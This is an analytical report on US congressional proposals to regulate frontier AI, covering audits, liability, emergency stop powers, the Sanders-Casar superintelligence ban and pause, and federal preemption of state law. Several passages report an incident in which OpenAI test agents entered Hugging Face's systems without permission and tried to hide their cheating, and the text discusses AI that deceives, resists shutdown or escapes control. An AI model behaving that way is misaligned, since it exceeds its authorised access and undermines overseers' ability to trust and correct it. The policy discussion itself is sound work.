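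Assessors could also be too lenient with the developers that hire them. Under the Frontier Act, very large developers choose and pay their own assessors, who have a reason to go easy on a client worth millions. Only a handful of companies would need assessors, so losing one client could ruin an assessor. The bill requires assessors to disclose their funding and show their independence from the industry, and their reports go straight to the government. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would check each year whether assessors were independent. These are sensible protections, but the bill also shields licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe they failed to foresee. That may encourage firms to enter a risky business, but it also removes one reason for them to be thorough.

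Critics also worry that rules written with the industry's help will hurt small competitors. Representative Jay Obernolte's office answers that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". The bill's tiers support that claim, because a start-up below the training threshold would have no obligations. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's outlet that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside auditing. The companies may like these measures because they are reasonable or because they are easy to comply with, and we can't tell which from their support alone.

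The bills' computing thresholds will become outdated as training methods improve, because models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may become as dangerous as those the bills cover today. Neither main bill handles this well. The Frontier Act would let the under secretary raise its thresholds but never lower them. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the energy secretary could propose any new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, which normally needs the president's signature too. Both provisions protect small developers from regulators who want to expand their authority, but they also make the law likely to miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

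Finally, how well an emergency power works depends on the official who holds it. The commerce secretary serves at the president's pleasure and could use an order to punish a company the White House dislikes. House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions on chip exports. The secretary could also fail to act, since an official who agreed with Trump that the danger is a hoax would never find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the Frontier Act gives nobody the power to overrule that judgement.

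To address the first danger, Obernolte and Trahan's bill sets deadlines and requires written findings, notice to Congress and eventual court review. Even so, a company could lose the use of a model for up to 45 days before a judge heard most of its objections. The bill also makes its emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. Roll Call reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. An exclusive procedure would protect companies from such improvised bans when the stated reason was imminent catastrophe. It would also invalidate the Homeland Security power in the AI Kill Switch Act unless Congress wrote an explicit exception, so members who support both bills would have to choose which official should decide.

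## The case for making developers pay for harm

The testing bills would do little for people a model has already harmed. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one causes, would compensate them without creating a new regulator. Victims or government lawyers sue, and an ordinary court decides who pays. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and it can choose how, because no agency prescribes a method.

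The bills draw on three legal ideas:

- Negligence is causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, as when a developer tests hacking agents on a network that it has not properly cut off from the internet.
- Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was, so a developer would owe a hospital for the damage its agent did even if it had followed best practice.
- Product liability covers harm from defective products and can rest on negligence or strict liability. An example is a coding agent that deletes a customer's files because of a flaw in its design.

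### Hawley's argument and its appeal

Senator Josh Hawley wants the law to treat AI agents like any other product. At a hearing he chaired on 30 September 2026, he argued that every other manufacturer has to pay when a faulty product hurts people, Krishnan reported. His principle is "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He predicted that companies would train their agents more carefully if they knew they would be liable for the agents' actions.

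Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and his argument for liability doesn't depend on the answer. A legislator who finds talk of extinction absurd can still want a company to pay when its AI agent crashes a hospital's computers.

Liability appeals to Republicans who distrust agencies. It doesn't require a federal official to approve an AI model, and courts already apply similar rules to cars and drugs. Hawley sponsors the AI LEAD Act with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces parts of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators.

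Democrats who distrust companies favor liability because victims can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. Durbin argued that "opening the courtroom" would force companies to design for safety, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill adds that, without liability, society pays for the companies' decisions.

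Some of Trump's allies also favour liability, but under existing law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks think this would work better than new rules. Other Republicans would change the law, in opposite directions. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft by Marsha Blackburn that would require developers, and the businesses that use their systems, to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. PYMNTS reports that Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed shielding developers from some lawsuits over tools that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use, if the developers publish key details of the tools' design.

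### What existing law already covers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids intentional access to a computer without authorisation. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), it also lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000. But Sokhansanj argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) that the July incident involved no such intent and that Congress may need to act.

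A developer can be negligent without intending harm. At a panel in Washington, experts discussed whether OpenAI had isolated its tests adequately, monitored the agents and reacted quickly enough, according to Keith (2026), in *Panel*. A court would ask much the same questions in a negligence case. Product liability may also apply. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let such claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward, without deciding whether the company was liable.

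A court may soon test some of these theories. Dickinson Wright reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. The firm also notes that one of the largest AI providers now has terms that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Those terms can't bind an outsider like Hugging Face, which never agreed to them.

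### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which US senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, is the most detailed of the liability bills. Its findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them, but its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that makes predictions or decisions. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and individuals, alone or as a class, could sue over injury, death, property damage, financial or reputational loss, and serious emotional harm.

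A claimant would have to show that one of four faults more likely than not existed and caused the harm.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | No reasonable alternative existed |
| Poor warnings | The developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, and did not warn users adequately | The risk was obvious to the user |
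| Broken promise | The product did not live up to an express claim about it | The product matched the claim |
| Dangerous defect (strict liability) | The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed | Another party's substantial modification was the sole cause |

The bill makes some of this easier to prove. A claimant would not need to show an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", and a court could infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects usually cause. The definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not avoid liability by saying that it never designed its agent to hack. Compliance with safety regulations would help a developer's case but not settle it. Contracts could not waive a victim's rights.

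The LEAD Act would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, including the Hugging Face incident, but it fits that incident badly. Strict liability and the test for careless design both apply to the product as it was when the developer sold or distributed it, and OpenAI never released the prototype. The bill also omits companies from its list of who may sue, although its definition of a claimant includes corporations. Hugging Face might therefore have had to argue for its right to sue before a court considered what OpenAI had done.

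### The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to people and companies that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop an actual or attempted hacking offence.

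A developer could answer that its safeguards were reasonable, or that it had no reason to know what its agent could do. In a case like the July incident, OpenAI could hardly claim ignorance, because it was measuring its models' hacking ability at the time. The case would depend on whether its barriers and monitoring were good enough for agents with reduced safeguards. Prosecutors could not charge OpenAI with the new offence over the July incident itself, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

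Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, released in draft on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Grande (2026) writes in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that victims would seek damages. Crowell & Moring add that both the developers and the operators of agents could be liable for hacking.

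The standard of fault in the final text will determine how much easier such suits become. Under a negligence standard, a company like Hugging Face would have to prove that the developer was careless, mostly from records the developer holds. Under strict liability, it would have to prove only that the developer's agents did the damage. The defences allowed also matter, because a developer might try to pay less by blaming the victim's weak security.

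### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Liability deters too little when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth. If a developer worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of harm, it goes bankrupt, but its shareholders lose only what they invested, and the victims or taxpayers bear at least $9 trillion of the losses.

Suppose this disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a safeguard costing $4 billion a year would prevent it.

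- The expected harm to society is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year.
- The expected cost to the developer is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year.

Society would gain $6 billion a year from the safeguard, but the developer would spend $4 billion on it and save $1 billion, so a developer that cared only about money would not adopt it.

The same developer could pay in full for a disaster costing $500 billion, so liability would give it the right incentive. That incentive weakens as the harm grows beyond the developer's assets, and after human extinction there would be no court to award damages. Murphy wants negligent executives to face prison, a threat that doesn't depend on a company's wealth. But prosecutors would have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and panellists whom Keith heard warned against assuming criminal intent just because an agent broke the law.

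### Compulsory insurance and punitive damages

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for the risk before any harm occurred. In the example, an insurer that covered the full $10 trillion would have to charge about $10 billion a year, plus its costs. The developer could avoid most of that premium by buying the $4 billion safeguard. The insurer would also have its own money at stake when it inspected the developer's precautions.

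The Washington panel discussed a model from nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It requires reactor operators to carry private insurance and contribute to a common pool after a large accident, and it caps their total liability. A similar scheme for AI would guarantee victims some money. But no private insurer could pay $10 trillion, and insurers have almost no record of AI disasters from which to set a premium. If liability were capped, developers would still not pay for harm above the cap. The government could cover the rest, but it would have to charge developers for the risk, or taxpayers would be subsidising them.

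In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe. The developer would pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

In the example, the developer does not pay for $9 billion a year of expected harm under ordinary liability. Suppose its practices also have a one in ten chance each year of causing a near miss. Punitive damages of $90 billion per near miss would raise its expected annual costs from $1 billion to $10 billion. The developer would then buy the $4 billion safeguard if it also prevented the near misses.

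That figure depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the right award would be $9 billion instead of $90 billion. American law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court also indicated in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so if Hugging Face had lost $5 million, punitive damages would probably have to be less than $50 million.

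Huge awards could also encourage developers to hide near misses, so the proposal would work best alongside mandatory incident reporting. The LEAD Act contains neither Weil's rule nor an insurance requirement.

### Causation

Conservative critics object to making a toolmaker pay for another person's crime. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the Hawley-Murphy bill to charging a carmaker for a robbery because the thieves drove away in one of its cars. The comparison works for a person who tells an ordinary agent to steal data, but it fits the July incident poorly because no human chose the target and OpenAI both built and ran the agents.

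Even without a human criminal, it can be hard to show whose fault caused the harm. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that AI systems may change after release and involve developers, data providers, deployers and users. Under the LEAD Act, which deals with part of this problem, a business that substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it would be liable as if it were the developer. If both were at fault, each would be liable for its share, but a court would still have to decide how much each contributed. If a terrorist used a model's advice to make a weapon, for instance, the victims would need to show that the advice made a difference.

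Victims may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the attack until OpenAI came forward. A liability law would have given OpenAI a financial reason to stay silent, unless another law required it to report.

### Open-weight models and small developers

Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor every copy, take back a dangerous one or stop users from removing its safeguards. Critics therefore fear that liability for everything users do would end open releases, which researchers and small companies depend on.

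The LEAD Act has no exemption for open-weight models, but it would spare the original developer from strict liability when someone else's substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm. This defence covers only changes that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated. People often strip safeguards from open models, so a court might find that the developer should have expected it. Supporters of liability could argue that a developer who can't recall a model should take more care before releasing it. The remaining dispute is over how much openness is worth giving up. A narrower rule could hold developers liable only for dangerous abilities they knew about when they released the model.

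*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Small firms have particular reason to worry, because the LEAD Act lacks the computing and revenue thresholds that exempt most of them from the Frontier Act. Legal costs could ruin a start-up even if it won its case.

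Damages depend on harm, so a small firm whose product hurts nobody owes nothing. Exempting small firms would also leave some victims unpaid, and these firms are the most likely to go bankrupt after a large accident. A company worth $10 million that causes $1 billion of harm can pay only 1% of it. The LEAD Act would let victims seek compensation from a business that used the system if its developer was insolvent, but this could make an innocent customer pay. Compulsory insurance for dangerous systems would make that less likely, though a start-up might find the premium as hard to afford as a lawsuit.

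## The case for a pause and a ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to ban superintelligence. They also want to pause the most advanced AI development until the government has rules for it. The testing and liability bills would let a company keep building more powerful systems while others check its work or make it pay for damage.

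### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows how to control a system that is more capable than people at most things.
2. The leaders of the companies trying to build one admit that they could lose control of it.
3. If they did, the harm could be irreversible.
4. Therefore the companies should wait until somebody knows how to control such a system, or never build it.

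The companies' admissions carry weight because the companies know their systems best. AP reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and that Elon Musk warned in 2023 of "civilization destruction". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course.

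These are personal judgements, since nobody has observed a superintelligent system. But the argument doesn't depend on extinction being likely, because humanity could recover from a few years' delay but not from extinction.

Sanders adds that the companies won't stop on their own. According to MeriTalk, his office noted on 3 September that they had promised to pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. The complaint was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had by then briefly paused some of its training.

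The argument that nobody can yet control superintelligence supports a pause better than a permanent ban, because the reason to forbid it disappears once somebody can. A permanent ban needs a further premise, for example that no evidence of control could ever be good enough, or that even an obedient superintelligence would give its owners too much power. Casar touches on the second of these when he warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans".

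### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Under the Act, a system is superintelligent if it meets either of two tests. The sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes them as follows:

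- The system "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".
- The system has the capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

The sponsors' first definition was broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, included systems that only matched people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

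The permanent ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A separate ban covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

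According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the Frontier Act and the Risk Evaluation Act, so the pause would also cover weaker models. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules.

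After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The Frontier Act, by contrast, lets a company release a model unless an official orders it not to. The department could also order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it, and it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

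The penalties include what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a court action that could force a company to dissolve and stop doing business permanently. Company decision-makers and individuals working outside any company could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. Other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry.

The Act would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and using tools such as export controls to prevent it abroad. These provisions partly answer the objection that China would not stop. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear arms talks with Mikhail Gorbachev.

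### Two hard cases

The Act's test of cognitive performance doesn't require autonomy. A system that can only answer questions would therefore be illegal if it outperformed leading scientists at research and surpassed people in most other domains. If it excelled in only a few sciences, it would not meet that test. It would probably not meet the other test either, which Stan describes as an ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

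The precursor ban might still apply, because a system that outperformed leading biologists could probably help someone design a biological weapon even if it never acted by itself.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal define superintelligence differently in their testing bill. According to the summary on the website Congress Docket, their definition includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, so a system that only answered questions would probably not qualify.

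The Act may prohibit an existing model that engineers use to write code and run experiments for its successor, though it is hard to call such a model superintelligence. Crowell & Moring lists the ability to accelerate AI research and development among the Act's criteria, along with the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. The firm presents these as part of the definition of superintelligence, while Roll Call describes a separate category of precursors. Roll Call's reading fits the sponsors' two-part definition better, but the model could be illegal under either reading.

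The research criterion, read literally, would cover any good programming model, because AI researchers write programs. Casar describes the target more narrowly as the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which would allow models that help engineers but ban those that replace them. But companies hand work to their models one task at a time, so it would be hard to say when a model had gone from helping engineers to replacing them.

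The Act would therefore affect some current systems, though probably not as superintelligence. Whether they count as superintelligence depends on which humans the Act compares them with. A prosecutor could argue that some current models already do better than an average adult in most fields of written work, but the case would be much weaker if the comparison were with the best expert in each field.

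The precursor ban is more likely to apply to current models. The agents in the July incident entered Hugging Face's systems without permission and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The department could supervise the removal of such capabilities instead of having the whole model destroyed. Removing the ability to speed up AI research could be difficult, though, because it comes largely from general programming skill.

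The pause would be simpler to apply because it depends on the computing power used in training. A company could apparently keep offering a chatbot it had already released, but it could not improve one above the threshold. Tom's Guide concludes that the bill would not automatically ban every existing chatbot.

### The Khanna and El-Sayed proposals

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, cosponsored the Sanders-Casar bill and is also planning his own Human Control Over AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, which cites news reports, Khanna's bill would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards was in place. That is narrower than a pause on all advanced AI, but it would raise the same question about models that help with research.

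Khanna's bill would also create an offence of "crimes against humanity" for deploying AI models that destroy civilian populations, though prosecution would come too late to help the victims. Another of his penalties could work earlier, because it would apply to AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards, even if no one has been hurt.

Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Michigan Senate seat in November, built on the Sanders-Casar plan. His framework would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. He also wants mandatory reporting of breaches and an independent AI safety agency, rather than the cabinet department that Sanders and Casar propose. An independent agency might be harder for a president to control, depending on how its leaders were appointed and removed.

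### Bans, pauses and agreed slowdowns

A permanent ban has no built-in end, though a later Congress could repeal it. A conditional pause ends when a condition set in advance is met, such as the adoption of safety rules. In a slowdown agreed among companies, development continues more slowly, and the companies decide how long to keep to the agreement.

Senator Sanders has supported both bans and pauses. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), which he introduced in March 2026, would impose a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. A draft from his office quoted two earlier appeals by AI researchers and technology leaders. One sought a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a 2023 model. The other, whose supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, sought to prohibit superintelligence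 until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and controllable.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar ban | Superintelligence | Repeal by Congress |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Training and modification of advanced AI | A staffed department with safety rules |
| Data centre moratorium | Construction of new data centres | A law to protect the public from AI |
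| Appeal backed by Hinton and Bengio | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Khanna's planned bill | Models capable of recursive self-improvement | Federal safeguards |
| Amodei's call for slower development | The growth of models' capabilities | The companies' own decision |

Hinton and Bengio's condition fits the argument about control more closely than the Sanders-Casar pause does. A department could hire its staff and write its rules before scientists had a reliable way to control superintelligence. The permanent ban narrows this gap because it would remain in force after the pause ended. But if scientists did solve the problem, Congress would have to vote to lift the ban before anyone could build superintelligence.

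*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments might have little time left to act if they wait for clearer signs of danger. A few more years of progress might push AI well beyond human level in nearly all domains, and AI systems that do AI research make the timing even harder to predict.

Outside Congress, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign in early December 2026 to halt all frontier AI development. It modeled the effort on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good legislation. His argument relies on Congress being slow, but Congress would first have to pass a law imposing the pause.

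### Republican proposals to slow development

AP reported on 4 December that some Republicans had joined Democrats in introducing proposals to slow AI development, but did not name the Republicans or the bills. The members whom The Standard, Roll Call and Crowell & Moring name as supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill are all Democrats, except Sanders. He was the only sponsor of his data centre moratorium when he introduced it in the Senate.

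AP may have been counting narrower bills. Nathaniel Moran's kill-switch bill and Jay Obernolte's Frontier Act would let an official stop a particular model, and Hawley's testing bill would block the release of a model whose developer refused to take part in testing. All three could slow a company, but none would halt frontier development across the industry.

Steve Bannon opposes new data centres, as Sanders does. His opposition suggests that some Republican voters might accept a slowdown, but he has no vote in Congress.

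### Objections and replies

The permanent ban would be hard to enforce because nobody can tell whether a system exceeds human performance until someone has built and tested it. Sanders and Casar try to catch problems earlier by requiring plans before development, monitoring systems throughout their lives and banning precursors. Casar wants a federal agency like the ones that oversee nuclear technology, and he opposes relying only on auditors paid by the companies, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. The nuclear comparison is limited because inspectors can count uranium and, to some extent, advanced chips, but a finished model is a set of files that people can copy.

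A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving the new department's posts empty, or end it early by appointing people who would write weak rules. The ban on modifying covered systems could also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault, unless the law made an exception for safety work.

Casar responds to fears of losing AI's benefits by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Specialised medical tools trained with less computing power could continue. But new general-purpose models that doctors and scientists might use would have to wait, and the permanent ban would rule out any benefits a safe superintelligence could offer.

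Some groups worried about superintelligence think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Sanders answers the charge of alarmism by comparing himself to a parent who would rather sound the alarm than sleep through a danger, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

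The bill has poor prospects in Congress. Its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January, and Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams thinks he did not know the word's technical meaning, but he clearly opposed slowing AI down.

The sponsors want Democrats to make the bill a top priority in the next Congress, and Sanders is also trying to influence elections. Candidates "have got to start talking about it now", he said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and another original sponsor, wants the party's agenda to include a pause and a ban from the first day. El-Sayed will join the Senate in January as another supporter, and William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat who campaigned for a pause, will join the House. But a bill without Republican sponsors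 would struggle to win the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

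## Where the remedies conflict: state law, China and who decides

Legislators who agree that frontier models need oversight still disagree about whether federal law should replace state law, whether American limits would let China take the lead, and who should have the power to stop a model. Members of the same party often disagree on all three.

### Ceilings and floors

When federal law preempts, or overrides, state law on the same subject, it can set either a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling stops states from demanding more than federal law does, while a floor sets a minimum that states may add to. Suppose federal law gives developers 72 hours to report a dangerous incident, and a state wants the report within 24. A developer could ignore the state's deadline under a ceiling but would have to meet it under a floor.

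A federal ceiling gives companies one set of rules, but if Congress writes a weak rule, no state can make up for it. A floor lets states respond to new dangers while Congress is deadlocked, but the rules may vary from state to state.

### The 99 to 1 vote and later attempts

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, without setting federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Senator Ted Cruz tied a version of the moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on imitations of musicians' voices, negotiated a shorter version with him, then abandoned it and moved to strike the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

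The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz voted to strike it once it was sure to fail. Senators were also rejecting a ban that offered nothing in return, so their votes are weak evidence of how they would treat preemption paired with federal safety rules. By March 2026, Blackburn was promoting her own national framework, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

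In late 2025, House Republican leaders failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it judged onerous. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the policy depended on lawsuits and withheld funding. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the policy had stalled in the courts by June 2026 and faced opposition from Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters.

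The administration lobbied state legislators too. In February 2026 it told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee had approved the bill unanimously, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Local issues may explain his win, but his dispute with the White House evidently didn't turn most Republican primary voters against him.

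The White House argued in its March framework that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model. It also protects whistleblowers. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American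 AI Act* (2026).

These laws are similar enough that a company could probably comply with all three by publishing one thorough plan, reporting by the shortest deadline and hiring an auditor. That weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier safety. But more states may soon legislate, and their laws may differ more. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

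Federal proposals can be stricter than state laws. California counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it qualified on another ground, such as a model deceiving its developer. The Frontier Act lists loss of control without requiring death or injury, so replacing California's law with the federal one would strengthen the duty to report on this point.

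### Preemption in the federal bills

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. In the draft, development meant everything a developer does before deployment. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the block would cover a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content.

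In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause to challenge state measures in court. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made the bill harmful on balance. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

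Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in July. Section 9 of their bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors and control over what they buy. Nat Purser, the audit advocate, had concerns about the June draft but welcomed the narrower clause in a statement on Capitol Releases.

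The July clause is still broad in two ways. It has no end date, unlike the three-year clause in June. It also protects every company that builds an AI model, although the federal duties start only at 10²⁶ training operations. A state therefore couldn't require a smaller developer to report a loss of control, and federal law wouldn't require it either.

The meaning of "new" may also be disputed, since California could argue that duties already in force are not new. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets, which would count against that argument.

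States would keep some power to enforce the federal rules. State attorneys general who opted in could receive reports and sue developers for penalties, but their suits would have to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

Trahan's outline of 19 November would make federal law a floor rather than a ceiling, generally letting states enforce laws that are at least as protective, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Parts of the three state laws might still be preempted. California usually allows 15 days to report an incident, while the Frontier Act allows 72 hours, so California's deadline could be preempted, though Illinois's audit requirement might survive. A state law can also be stricter than the federal one in some respects and weaker in others. Unless Congress said how to compare them, a court would have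 to decide whether to compare each duty separately or the laws as a whole.

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), but the negotiators have not published any text.

| Proposal | State rules it would override | Duration | Could states be stricter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most regulation of AI | Ten years | No |
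| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules on developing AI models | Three years | No |
| Frontier Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date | No |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, extent unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Not reported | Yes |

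### Who wants a single national rule

Supporters of a federal ceiling on state AI rules say companies need one standard. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two software and technology trade groups backed the June draft, as did Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, and the Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. Representative Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House commission on AI rejected the draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

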